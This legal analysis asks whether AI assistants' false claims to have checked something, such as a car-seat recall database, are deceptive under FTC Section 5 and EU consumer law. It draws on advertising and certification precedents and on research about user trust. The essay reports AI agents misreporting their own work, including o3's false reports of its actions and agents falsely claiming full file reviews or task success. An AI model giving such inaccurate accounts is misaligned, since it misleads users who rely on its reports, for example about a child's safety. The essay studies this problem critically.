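The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was apparently still a draft in early December 2026. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, lists it as a proposal. Comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August its entry gave no effective date. No final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC intends to apply Section 5 and would not create new legal duties.

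The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers in their marketing, expressly or by implication, that their products try to give "the best output possible" within "technological and resource constraints". Consumers therefore expect a system to pursue the objectives they give it. A company that deliberately designs its system to give worse answers for the sake of some other goal, and doesn't disclose this, is likely to deceive them. The FTC's main example is a company that trains a model to distort facts in order to correct what its developers regard as "historical injustices".

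The FTC quotes the companies' statements as evidence of the implied claim. OpenAI wrote that it was "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable". Anthropic described Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and compared talking to it with talking to "a brilliant friend" who gives information "grounded in evidence". xAI called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". Sayyed also quotes "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" from the material in the draft.

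The FTC's evidence is that consumers accept answers without further fact-checking over 90% of the time. The FTC took this figure from a Forbes article about Anthropic research that found users checked facts and claims in 8.7% of conversations.

The draft has several exceptions. A company can refuse to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect, and can limit answers for cybersecurity reasons. Footnote 46 excludes hallucinations. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request or expect.

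That disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, and a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC also considers a single notice unlikely to be enough if it later disappears into fine print. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be. By that standard, a company whose assistant often answers recall questions from memory would need to say so near the answers.

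The FTC also argues that the draft can override some state AI laws, and critics object to it on First Amendment grounds. Neither dispute affects whether the FTC has correctly identified an implied claim.

### Did the FTC find the claim or assume it?

Sayyed argues that the FTC has skipped the steps in its own 1983 statement. He says it should have shown, through facial analysis or extrinsic evidence, that a particular company made a particular representation. Instead, it inferred one promise on behalf of the whole industry from several companies' marketing. He considers much of the quoted language puffery and notes that, by the FTC's own account, AI companies only claim to "strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy". He would require evidence such as copy tests or surveys for each company and each representation.

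*Telebrands* gives the FTC some support, because it found specific claims about weight and muscles in advertisements that never expressly made them. But it concerned one company's advertisements for one belt, and the pictures, the product's name and the comparison with other belts all pointed to the same claims. "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking" don't point to a shared claim. Anthropic's "accurate" is the strongest of the quoted words, though it doesn't specify how often Claude is right or what Claude does before answering.

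The 90% figure doesn't fill the gap. Sayyed accepts that it may show people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they expect about the objectives of training. Szóka and colleagues suggest that people may simply be busy, lazy or not very interested in the question. The figure is weak evidence about verification claims for the same reason. A parent who doesn't check an answer may believe the assistant has already checked it, or may be willing to take a chance.

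ICLE, a law and economics research centre, thinks the FTC should be cautious about inferring what reasonable consumers expect in such a new market. It also points out that the companies warn users about errors. OpenAI has said that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic's terms warn that answers may contain material inaccuracies "even if they appear accurate". These warnings make it harder to argue that the companies promised correct answers. They are less relevant to the claim "I checked", because a user can know that an answer might be wrong and still believe the assistant looked it up.

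The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accuses the FTC of selectively exaggerating and minimising what AI companies have promised. Cato compares the draft to the agency's February 2026 warning that Apple News might be deceiving users by how it selects articles.

### Is there a baseline of accuracy?

*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, makes a more basic objection. It argues that the FTC imagines a neutral, accurate model that exists until developers interfere with it. But a model reflects design choices from the start. Before further training, it reproduces statistical patterns in text, including the mistakes, and any reliability comes from the developers' later work. So the model has no natural state for a company to depart from by "steering" it.

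ZwillGen adds that many questions have no single best answer. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three answers included Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King Jr. The third name was Albert Einstein in ChatGPT's answer and Henry Ford in the other two. ZwillGen considers none of these answers wrong. ACT, a trade association for app developers, likewise argues that "best output" isn't a uniform standard, because a creative-writing tool and an assistant for children have different purposes.

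This objection is persuasive against the draft's general theory, but it doesn't help a company whose assistant falsely writes "I checked", because that statement can be compared with whether the check happened. ZwillGen itself recommends the established approach of asking what a company claims about its system and whether it has evidence for the claim.

*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, calls the draft an important step. FDD wants the FTC to go further and treat undisclosed reliance on adversarial governments' media as a possible material omission. It argues that a fluent, confident style creates an impression of reliability that may not match the system's abilities, and that consumers may be misled about the "evidentiary basis" of an answer.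 It also proposes that developers keep records of their major data sources to support the accuracy claims they already make.

FDD is about where information came from, while a verification claim is about what the assistant did. Still, FDD's argument about style supports the idea that Answer D can convey something about the answer's basis. FDD cites research on trust to support this, but that research doesn't establish that users infer a lookup.

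Some opponents accept part of the FTC's reasoning. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, urged the agency not to adopt the draft. But they agree that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements and that the law can hold the companies to them. Sayyed supports the draft's standard for disclosure.

If a court accepted the FTC's theory, it might help the FTC challenge Answer D. Suppose a company makes its assistant skip most searches to save money, and the assistant answers the parent from memory with "It is clear". The FTC could argue that saving money was an undisclosed objective that made the answers worse. The company would reply that it had implicitly promised only the best output within "resource constraints", and that searches cost money. The draft doesn't clearly resolve this. A copy test on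 Answer D would give the FTC more direct evidence of what users expect.

### Does the exception for hallucinations cover "I checked"?

The FTC writes in footnote 46, as quoted by the Massachusetts Attorney General, that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves raise issues under Section 5" because they result "from technological and resource limitations that AI systems necessarily reflect", rather than from a decision to prioritise objectives contrary to what users reasonably expect.

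A company has a good argument that this covers a false "I checked". The sentence is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, because the model generates it in the same way as an invented court case. Usually nobody at the company wanted the assistant to report checks that it hadn't made. Developers have also trained models to admit failure, but the problem persists, which suggests a technical limit. The FTC drew the line at deliberate design decisions, so it seems to permit accidental false reports.

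The argument against the company begins with the word "necessarily". An assistant may be unable to avoid every factual mistake about car seats, but the company's software can record whether the assistant queried the database. The company could compare the answer with that record before showing it to the parent. This wouldn't catch every false claim, because claims of checking can be worded in many ways and some checks leave no log entry. But it should catch Answer A, which names a database that the assistant never queried.

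Design choices also affect how often these errors occur. ZwillGen points out that developers decide when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty, so hallucinations aren't purely a technical accident. In the experiments by Sethi and colleagues, adding one sentence that required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded nearly eliminated misleading answers. OpenAI attributed o3's false reports about its actions partly to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Training a model this way isn't quite a decision to mislead users, but developers could avoid it. The Massachusetts Attorney General warns that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, so a broad exception could quickly become outdated.

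The phrase "in and of themselves" further narrows the exception. It seems to mean that inaccuracy alone doesn't make an answer a violation. The case against Answer A rests on an express claim that the company's service did something for the customer, not on inaccuracy about car seats. The FTC could challenge that claim under its 1983 statement without using the draft's theory.

The second reading is more convincing for Answers A and B, particularly if the company knew about the problem and had a cheap way to reduce it. The first is more convincing for an isolated error that the company had tried to prevent. The current FTC would probably be reluctant to bring a case over such an error, whatever the footnote's exact scope. That wouldn't prevent state attorneys general or consumers from suing under state law, and a later Commission could withdraw the exception.

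## Earlier cases on false claims of testing, inspection and certification

The FTC could challenge an AI assistant's false claim to have checked something without a new legal theory about AI. For decades, it has brought cases against companies that claimed to have tested, inspected or certified something when they hadn't, or had done less than they claimed. In most of these cases, a person wrote the claim and the company showed it to every customer, whereas a language model generates "I checked" separately in each conversation, and the statement is often true.

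### The sandpaper test

Television commercials for Colgate-Palmolive's Rapid Shave shaving cream promised to prove its moisturising power on "tough, dry sandpaper". An actor spread the cream on what looked like sandpaper, and a razor immediately shaved it clean. The surface was really plexiglass with sand on it. Rapid Shave could shave real sandpaper, but only after soaking it for about 80 minutes.

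In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), Chief Justice Warren wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that commercials for Rapid Shave made three claims: that the product could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had verified this, and that viewers were watching the experiment. Colgate no longer disputed that it had misrepresented how long the sandpaper had to soak. The Court therefore assumed that the first two claims were true and held that the third was deceptive by itself.

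Colgate had argued that buyers care about how a product performs, not how an advertiser demonstrates it. A federal appeals court had largely agreed and twice refused to enforce the part of the FTC's order that dealt with props. Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart in partial dissent, thought a commercial was honest if viewers saw on the screen what they would have seen in reality. But Warren reasoned that Colgate had told viewers they could rely on "something other than" the seller's word. He found the case indistinguishable from those in which a seller falsely states that its product claims have been "certified", even if the claims are true and the seller has privately tested them.

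This reasoning also applies to an assistant that gives the right answer but falsely says it looked it up. A parent who is told only "It is clear" has to trust the assistant, while "I checked the recall database today" gives the parent a further reason to believe the answer. The claim to have checked is false even if the seat has no recall. The case against Answer A is in one respect stronger than the case against Colgate, because the Court assumed that Colgate had run a genuine experiment off camera, whereas the assistant ran no search.

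The decision permits some illusions. The appeals court had worried that commercials using mashed potato in place of ice cream would be prohibited. Warren answered that a commercial may show actors enjoying the potato, but may not invite viewers to judge the ice cream's texture by looking at the potato. By the same reasoning, an animation of moving dots while an assistant generates text is harmless. A label that reads "Checking recall records" is more like the sandpaper, because it gives the user a reason to trust the answer.

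### When a seller says that tests prove something

A separate line of cases concerns the evidence a seller must have before it advertises. In *Pfizer* (1972), the FTC considered advertisements claiming that a sunburn treatment called Un-Burn anaesthetised nerves in the skin. The Commission dismissed the complaint but held that a seller must have a reasonable basis for an objective product claim before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false and how easily the seller could obtain better evidence. The FTC later explained that an objective claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, so a seller without one deceives its customers.

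This rule could help the FTC with Answer D ("It is clear"). Suppose a shop's bot gives this answer about a car seat the shop sells. A missed recall could injure a child, and a database query costs almost nothing, so old training text seems a poor basis for the claim. The FTC could argue this without proving that parents take the answer to mean the bot checked a database. The argument fits a general assistant less well, because the FTC developed the rule for sellers' claims about their own products.

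An establishment claim is a claim that tests or studies prove something. A seller that says "tests prove" or "doctors recommend" must have at least the support it describes. The FTC set out this rule in a 1984 policy statement, which it attached to its decision in *Thompson Medical*, a case about an arthritis rub called Aspercreme. The FTC required two well-controlled clinical trials for Aspercreme's claims of pain relief, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the two-trial requirement in 1986.

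In *Removatron* (1989), which concerned a machine that supposedly removed hair permanently, the First Circuit distinguished between specific and general claims of proof. A seller that cites a particular kind of evidence must have that evidence, while one that says only "clinically proven" must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientists. A similar distinction applies to AI assistants. An assistant that says "I checked the recall database today" must have queried that database that day, while one that says "I've verified this" must have done whatever check a competent person would consider adequate.

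*POM Wonderful* (2015) shows that an advertising claim can be deceptive even when it is based on a real test. POM sold pomegranate juice and had spent more than $35 million on research. It advertised a 30% reduction in arterial plaque, based on a study of 19 patients, only 10 of whom drank the juice. A later trial with 289 participants found no significant difference overall. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FTC's finding of deception, but reduced the number of clinical trials POM would need for future disease claims from two to one. An AI assistant could similarly mislead a user by reporting a search that it did run, but for the wrong car seat.

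### Seals without inspections

Seals and certificates are more like an AI assistant's claim "I checked" than scientific studies are, because they indicate that somebody carried out a fairly routine inspection. Three FTC cases show how such claims can be false.

ControlScan sold seals that online shops displayed to reassure visitors about privacy and security. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), it had offered them since about October 2005 and had, "in many instances", done little or no verification. It gave its "Business Background Reviewed" seal to companies after confirming facts unrelated to security, such as their address and ownership. The "Privacy Reviewed" seal came with a statement that ControlScan reviewed participants' privacy policies, but it went to companies that had not posted a policy.

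Most of the seals also displayed "verified" beside the current date, but ControlScan scanned some sites only weekly and often did no further review of others. The FTC made this a separate count of deception. Presumably the date updated automatically, so software was already renewing a false report of a check every day. An assistant that relies on last week's search and writes "I checked today" would make much the same false claim.

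ControlScan settled without admitting the allegations. The *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2010) permanently prohibited the company from materially misrepresenting what verification anyone had done, or how often. It also required ControlScan to write to every company that had received one of the seals since January 2007, explaining the FTC's allegations and telling them to remove the four discontinued seals. The court entered a judgment for $750,000 but suspended it because ControlScan couldn't pay. Its founder gave up $102,000 in a separate settlement, according to the FTC.

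The FTC's *Nonprofit Management LLC and Jeremy Ryan Claeys; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2011) describes Tested Green, a business that sold environmental certifications from about February 2009 to April 2010 without making any inspections. Its advertising claimed more than 45,000 certifications, but it certified anyone who paid $189.95 for the "Rapid" version or $549.95 for the "Pro". Customers received a logo and a "certification verification page" to show to their own customers. Two organisations had supposedly endorsed the programme, but Tested Green's owner also owned both.

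The FTC alleged that the certification falsely conveyed that there had been an independent and objective evaluation. It also alleged that Tested Green had given other businesses the means to deceive the public, a theory that might also make a model's developer liable for false reports in someone else's app. The settlement required no payment and was due to last twenty years. It prohibited the company from misrepresenting "the fact that, or degree to which" anyone had evaluated a product's environmental benefits, which covers both invented and exaggerated checks.

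TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and told the public that it annually recertified every company displaying its seal. It carried out most of these reviews, but the FTC's *Complaint* alleged that it skipped more than 1,000 of them between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint also alleged that some clients' websites still described TRUSTe as a non-profit organisation years after it had become a for-profit company.

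TRUSTe agreed to settle in November 2014 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final the following March, required it to pay $200,000 and barred it from misrepresenting the steps in its reviews or how often it carried them out. For ten years, TRUSTe also had to explain under oath how it assessed participants in its children's privacy programme. The order runs until at least March 2035.

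New York's attorney general later brought a related case. According to *Privacy Certification Program Settles COPPA Violations with NYAG*, TRUSTe had failed to scan members' websites for prohibited tracking during some annual recertifications. This time, the alleged failure was an incomplete review, as when an AI assistant reads only part of a file.

The three FTC settlements show what the agency considers deceptive, but no court tested its reasoning in any of them.

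### What a seal promises

A private lawsuit shows more precisely what a seal implies. In 1966, a California woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's "Consumers' Guaranty Seal". She wore them the same day, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was badly hurt. She sued several companies, including the magazine's publisher, Hearst, alleging that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

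Ault (1969), in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp*, wrote for a California appeals court that Hearst's seal on the shoes implied it had taken "reasonable steps to make an independent examination" of them. If it hadn't, Hanberry could recover for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion. The court replied that Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested party with special knowledge, so it could be liable even for a careless opinion.

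The decision also limits what the seal meant. A buyer could infer at most that Hearst had tested samples and found the design and materials satisfactory, not that it had examined that particular pair. Ault therefore refused to make Hearst liable for every defective pair. This argument is usually weaker for an assistant's answer. If a parent asks about one car seat and the assistant writes "I checked", the statement is hard to read as meaning that somebody once checked a sample of similar seats.

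*Hanberry* decided only that the woman's claim could proceed, so it didn't establish whether Hearst had tested the shoes. It also had little immediate effect on publishers. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal described it as the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine. *Hanberry* is more useful for interpreting a seal than for predicting that magazines, or AI companies, will lose similar lawsuits.

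### Trust marks in EU law

EU law prohibits some false claims of approval outright. Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they would affect the average consumer's decisions. Point 2 covers displaying a trust mark or quality mark without authorisation. Point 4 covers false claims that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a product or trader. It also covers claiming a real approval without complying with its terms.

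Later amendments banned practices that depend more directly on checking. Under point 23b, a trader may not say that reviews come from real buyers unless it has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. Since September 2026, point 2a has prohibited sustainability labels not backed by a public authority or a certification scheme. Tested Green's certificates would probably violate this rule.

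These entries would cover only some AI answers. If a shop's assistant says "The safety regulator has approved this seat" and the regulator hasn't, point 4 seems to apply. If it says "All these reviews are from verified buyers" and nobody checked, point 23b applies. "I checked the recall database" is not a claim about outside approval or genuine reviews, so a regulator would have to use the Directive's general test for misleading actions. That test expressly covers misleading information about the results of "tests or checks carried out on the product".

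### Judging the process separately from the result

These cases support the rule that a claim to have carried out a process is false if the process did not take place, even if its supposed result was correct. A website with a ControlScan seal might have had excellent security, and a Tested Green customer might have run a very environmentally clean business, but neither fact would have meant that the claimed inspection took place.

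Under the rule, an investigator must first work out what process the words describe. That process may be less than a disappointed customer assumes, as in *Hanberry*, or more than the company intended, as with the date on ControlScan's seals. The rule isn't enough to decide a case about Answer D, because that answer describes no process.

A claim about a process is false if the process never took place, but even a real process can leave a misleading impression, as POM's studies did. A false claim about a process violates Section 5 only if it is material. The false demonstration in *Colgate* was material because it could persuade people to buy the shaving cream, whereas many people who read "I checked" have already paid for the assistant.

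### When no one wrote the claim

An AI company could accept all this and still argue that its case is different because nobody at the company decided to tell this parent that the assistant had checked this seat. By contrast, Colgate's advertising agency planned the sandpaper commercial, and ControlScan designed its own seals.

The closest earlier case involves Office Depot, whose shops offered a free computer check-up using software from Support.com. The program first asked customers whether their computer was slow, crashed often, showed virus warnings or had problems such as frequent pop-ups. It then appeared to scan the machine. According to the FTC, if a customer had answered yes to any of the four questions, the program reported that the scan had found symptoms of malware, even though the result did not depend on the scan. Staff then recommended repairs that could cost hundreds of dollars.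 *Federal Trade Commission v. Office Depot* (2019) alleged that this went on from at least 2009 until November 2016.

Like an AI assistant, the program took a customer's input and reported on a check it had supposedly just made for them. In both cases, the report could be the same whatever the check found. But Office Depot and Support.com had set the program up to do this, and they had known of complaints since at least 2012, when one employee wrote, "I cannot justify lying to a customer". The Washington State Attorney General's *An estimated 14,000 Washingtonians paid for repair services* counts customers in the state who bought repairs after such a warning. The two companies paid a total of $35 million to settle with the FTC.

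*FTC v. Ross* went to trial. Kristy Ross was an executive of a company whose internet advertisements told people that a scan had found viruses and illegal pornography on their computers. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit called the operation "scareware" because the company had scanned nothing and was selling software to remove the imaginary files. The trial court held Ross liable for about $163 million, and the appeals court upheld the judgment (Davis, 2014). The case is good authority that a false report of a computer scan is deceptive, but weaker authority on accidental false reports, because the company's whole business depended on false scans.

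Other cases are relevant to false claims that a company did not intend. In *Libbey-Owens-Ford Glass Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1965), a glass manufacturer's commercial used an open car window to demonstrate its glass. The manufacturer said that an independent film producer had done this without its knowledge, and that it had asked its advertising agency for a fair commercial. The Sixth Circuit held it liable anyway. A company that asks a model for honest answers and receives a false "I checked" is in a somewhat similar position, although the comparison is imperfect because the film producer knew that the window was open.

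EU law is clearer about honest mistakes. A Hungarian cable customer, Mr Szabó, asked his provider, UPC, when his paid period ended so that he could cancel his subscription then. UPC told him 10 February 2011, but the correct date was 10 January, so he ended up paying two providers for the same weeks. A Hungarian court called it a clerical error involving a single client and set aside UPC's fine of 25,000 forints. In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the European Court of Justice held that the false answer was still a misleading commercial practice. It didn't matter that the error was unintentional, that it affected one person or that he could have found the right date elsewhere.

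UPC's answer is much more like an AI assistant's answer than a television commercial is, because UPC was replying to one existing customer's question. Under *UPC*, false information must still be likely to affect a transactional decision. Szabó chose his cancellation date because of UPC's answer, and a parent might decide to buy a car seat because an assistant said "I checked". A parent who asks about a seat they already own may not be making a transactional decision.

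### How often must the claim be false?

No court appears to have set an error rate above which false reports of checking become deceptive. The earlier cases range from businesses that never made the advertised check to one that usually did.

| Case | How often the claim was false | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tested Green | Every certification | None |
| *Ross* | Every scan | $163 million judgment |
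| Office Depot and Support.com | "In numerous instances" | $35 million |
| ControlScan | "In many instances" | $750,000, suspended, plus $102,000 from its founder |
| TRUSTe | Less than 10% of scheduled reviews, by its own count | $200,000 |

The payments weren't proportional to the error rates. Payments of this size would also be harder for the FTC to obtain now, because the ControlScan, Office Depot and *Ross* cases relied on a type of court action that the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2021 can't be used to obtain monetary relief.

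The TRUSTe case matters most here because the FTC alleged deception even though the company's claim was usually true. In a statement about the settlement, TRUSTe (2014) said that it had skipped less than 10% of its scheduled reviews. It skipped more than 1,000, so by that figure it must have scheduled more than 10,000.

TRUSTe had promised to review every client every year, so a single omission made the promise false. A single omission would also disprove the claim "Our assistant always checks before answering." An AI company could reply that "I checked" covers only one conversation. This distinction doesn't help the company much, because the statement is still false if the assistant didn't check in that conversation.

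The error rate affects how likely the FTC is to act. Section 5 prohibits deceptive "acts" as well as "practices", so its wording doesn't require a pattern. But the FTC must believe that a case would be in the public interest, and it would have trouble justifying one over a few scattered mistakes. In the EU, the European Court of Justice found no minimum frequency in the Directive, but it said that national authorities could consider how often a practice occurred when choosing a proportionate sanction.

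The way a company calculates its error rate can make the problem look much smaller. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a day, 50,000 of them say "I checked", and 1,000 of those statements are false. The company could report an error rate of 0.1% of all answers. For a parent who has just read "I checked", the relevant rate is 2%, because only 50,000 answers claimed a check. TRUSTe's figure is comparable to the 2%, because it is the share of promised reviews that TRUSTe skipped.

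Some research on AI agents allows a similar calculation. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, agents opened every file in 32% of cases and falsely claimed a full review in 36%. Even if the agents also claimed a full review every time they did one, more than half of those claims were false. In the customer service conversations that Advani studied, agents succeeded in 8,146 and falsely reported success in 616. If they also reported every real success, about 7% of their reports of success were false, which is within the range TRUSTe admitted. Most of those reports were about completing tasks rather than checking something.

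An average can also hide where failures occur. TRUSTe said that all the reviews it skipped were for clients with multi-year agreements. Its overall rate of skipped reviews was below 10%, but the rate for those clients must have been higher, and visitors to their websites had no way of knowing that. AI assistants' false reports cluster too. Sethi and colleagues found a cluster in cases where a tool reported success but returned a blank value. A company might have a very low overall rate of false reports and still mislead many of the users whose searches failed in that way. Such a pattern would make a stronger case against the company than the same number of false reports scattered at random, because the company could find and fix the cause.

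The error rate would matter most after the FTC had won an order. When ControlScan settled, the FTC noted that each violation of an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000, and the maximum has risen since. If an order prohibited all false reports of checking and a court counted each one as a violation, 1,000 false reports a day could in theory bring penalties of up to $16 million a day, even at the old maximum. An AI company would therefore probably ask for an order requiring reasonable steps to prevent such reports. It could cite *Colgate*, where the Court said that heavy penalties make it important for orders to be clear and precise.

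*Colgate* is less helpful to a company that says it can't prevent its assistant from making false reports. The advertisers had complained that telling viewers they weren't seeing a real test would be impractical. Warren replied that this would mean television wasn't suited to that kind of commercial, "not that the commercial must survive at all costs". An AI company that can't make "I checked" reliable could likewise keep the phrase out of its assistant's answers.

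## Whether the claim matters to users and whether a warning cures it

A false "I checked" violates Section 5 only if it is material, meaning likely to affect what users choose or do. Even if it is, the company can point to the assistant's on-screen notice that AI can make mistakes.

### Which claims the FTC presumes to be material

The FTC often needs no evidence that a claim matters to consumers. Under its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, it presumes that a claim is material if the claim is express, concerns health or safety, is implied and evidence shows that the seller intended to make it, or is one the seller knew or should have known was false. Depending on the facts, it also presumes that claims about a product's central characteristics, such as performance, are material.

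For other implied claims, the FTC promises "special caution" in endnote 48 of the statement to make sure that the claim is material. The FTC may then need a reliable survey, credible testimony, or proof that products with the advertised feature cost more than similar products without it. In *Kraft*, a case about cheese slices, for example, the FTC could point to a survey in which 71% of respondents rated calcium content as very or extremely important. A company can offer evidence to rebut any of the presumptions.

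The FTC could presume that Answer A ("I checked the recall database today and it is clear") is material, either because it is an express claim or because it concerns a child's safety. An AI company might still dispute the first ground. The FTC justifies the presumption for express claims by quoting a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court opinion, according to which a business willing to promote its products probably believes that consumers are interested in the advertising. But nobody at the AI company decided to tell this parent about a database, so the sentence is weak evidence of what the company thinks parents want.

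That objection has some force, but it doesn't affect the presumption for safety. It would matter more if the assistant had written "I checked, and the match starts at seven." The FTC might then consider prices. Developers that sell access to their models often charge separately for web searches, which suggests that customers value the searches, though the charge also reflects the cost of running them.

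A company might instead prove that its assistant answers questions about recalls just as accurately from memory. This probably wouldn't help, because the FTC doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are justified. If parents would rather have an answer from the database, the claim matters if that preference affects what they do. The Supreme Court took a similar view of the fake sandpaper test in *Colgate-Palmolive*.

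Answers C and D contain at most an implied claim of checking. For Answer C ("It is clear" and an unopened link), the company's design documents could settle whether the claim matters to users if they show that the company added links to make answers look researched. For Answer D ("It is clear"), the subject of the question helps show that the claim matters, since whether anyone looked up a safety recall is itself a matter of safety. If the parent had asked what colours the seat comes in, the FTC would need evidence that the claim matters to users.

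Sayyed criticises the FTC draft accuracy statement for presuming that its implied claim is material across a whole industry. He thinks the FTC may well be able to prove materiality, but that endnote 48 requires it to try, especially if the alleged distortion affects only some answers.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

The draft's main evidence about users' behaviour is the figure that they accept answers without fact-checking over 90% of the time. The FTC's citation for this figure is a Forbes article headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI".

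The original research measured something narrower. Anthropic (2026) used one of its own models to classify 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 by which of 11 behaviours they contained. Anthropic considers these behaviours signs of skilled AI use. One of them, "checks facts and claims that matter", appeared in 8.7% of the conversations and was absent from the other 91.3%.

Forbes restated a share of conversations as a share of users, and the FTC restated that as a share of the times when consumers accept an output. These quantities differ because someone who checks facts in one conversation out of ten still counts as a user who fact-checks, and a user may check only one of dozens of answers in a long conversation.

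The study also missed most of the ways people check answers. A parent who reads Claude's answer and then opens the recall database in another tab would count as not having checked. Anthropic acknowledges that users may compare an answer with their own knowledge, or test it elsewhere, without mentioning it in the chat. Some conversations, such as those about a poem, presumably contained no facts worth checking. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people leave important answers unchecked.

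The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it would have left out a parent who asks one question and leaves. Anthropic also warns that its users probably skew towards early adopters. If less experienced users check less often, the rate of checking in the wider population could be lower than 8.7%.

In the study, users visibly checked facts in 5.5% of conversations where Claude produced a document, a program or something similar, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Anthropic suggests that users may check less because polished work looks finished, but also that they may test a program by running it, or care less about facts when they are designing something.

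An AI company could use the FTC's statistic to argue that "I checked" can't have stopped nine parents in ten from opening the database, because they would never have opened it. But the claim can affect their other decisions, such as whether to buy the seat or put a child in it. The parents who would otherwise have checked are also the most likely to change their behaviour when an assistant says it already has.

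### How links, wording and length affect trust

Experiments give better evidence than chat logs, because researchers can change one feature of an answer and see what people do. Several suggest that signs of research make people trust an answer whether or not the research is real.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues varied the citations attached to a chatbot's answers. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Trust fell when participants checked the citations. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral ran a randomised experiment on a large sample representative of the US population. Links also increased trust, even when they were wrong or invented.

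These results support the view that Answer C is material, since people can trust a link the assistant never opened as much as a real source. The company could reply that the link lets parents check the answer themselves. It could cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on LLMs* (2025), in which Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with an AI system's help. Participants relied less on the system's wrong answers when it provided sources.

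In everyday use, people seldom open the links in AI answers. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to results pages that had one. Some may not have needed to, but a link can't correct a false impression for people who don't open it.

The wording of an answer also affects what people do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and, in most conditions, answers from a fictional AI search engine. Participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right when its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."). Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. So people seem to respond to what an assistant writes about itself.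 "I checked" is also a first-person statement, though the experiment tested expressions of doubt, not claims about work done.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. The experiment with 308 people found that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Answer A is longer than Answer D, so in any test of Answer A, part of its effect might come from the extra length and not from the claim that the extra words make.

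### Relying on an answer and believing that it was checked

Parents may rely on "It is clear" because they believe the assistant checked the recall database, because they think an answer from memory is good enough, or because they are in a hurry. Only the first group has been misled about whether the assistant checked.

Almost all the research measures reliance or trust through ratings, clicks and how often people agree with the system. No published study seems to measure how many users believe an assistant made a particular check, or whether a false "I checked" makes them less likely to check for themselves.

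The closest evidence comes from research on how people think assistants work. O'Brien and colleagues cite interviews and observations of people using an AI assistant to find information. The users commonly expected it to look things up in a database or follow fixed rules, and to answer from retrieved information instead of training data. Their confidence depended on its search-like behaviour. These expectations are roughly what would make Answer D misleading, but they concern assistants in general, not a particular answer.

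The programming conversations that O'Brien and colleagues themselves analysed are less direct evidence, because some of the users who asked the chatbot to open a web page may only have been experimenting. The researchers also dropped a category for users who seemed to think the chatbot could test a program, because they couldn't agree on whether asking if code "works" meant that the user expected the chatbot to run it.

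A fairly simple experiment could fill the gap. Researchers would randomly show parents Answer A or Answer D and give them a button that opens the real recall database. A third group would see an answer as long as Answer A, with a harmless sentence about child safety in place of the claim. The effect on conduct would be

effect = share who open the database after the harmless sentence − share who open it after "I checked"

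If, to use invented numbers, 40% of parents opened it after the harmless sentence and 25% after "I checked", the claim would have stopped 15 parents in every 100 from looking. A difference near zero would be good evidence for the company and could rebut the presumption that Answer A is material. The researchers could then ask each parent how they thought the assistant had reached its answer, to measure belief separately.

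### When fine print is not enough

If the claim is material, the company's remaining defence is the warning. US courts have long refused to let a company correct a misleading message with a disclosure that few people will notice.

Between 1999 and 2000, a group of companies mailed 4.4 million offers of internet access to individuals and small businesses. Each contained a cheque, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice (Tushnet, 2006, *Misleading checks work -- until the FTC catches you*). Small print on the back disclosed that anyone who cashed the cheque was signing up for the service, which then appeared as a monthly charge on their phone bill. More than 225,000 people and businesses cashed the cheques, but fewer than 1% of them used the service.

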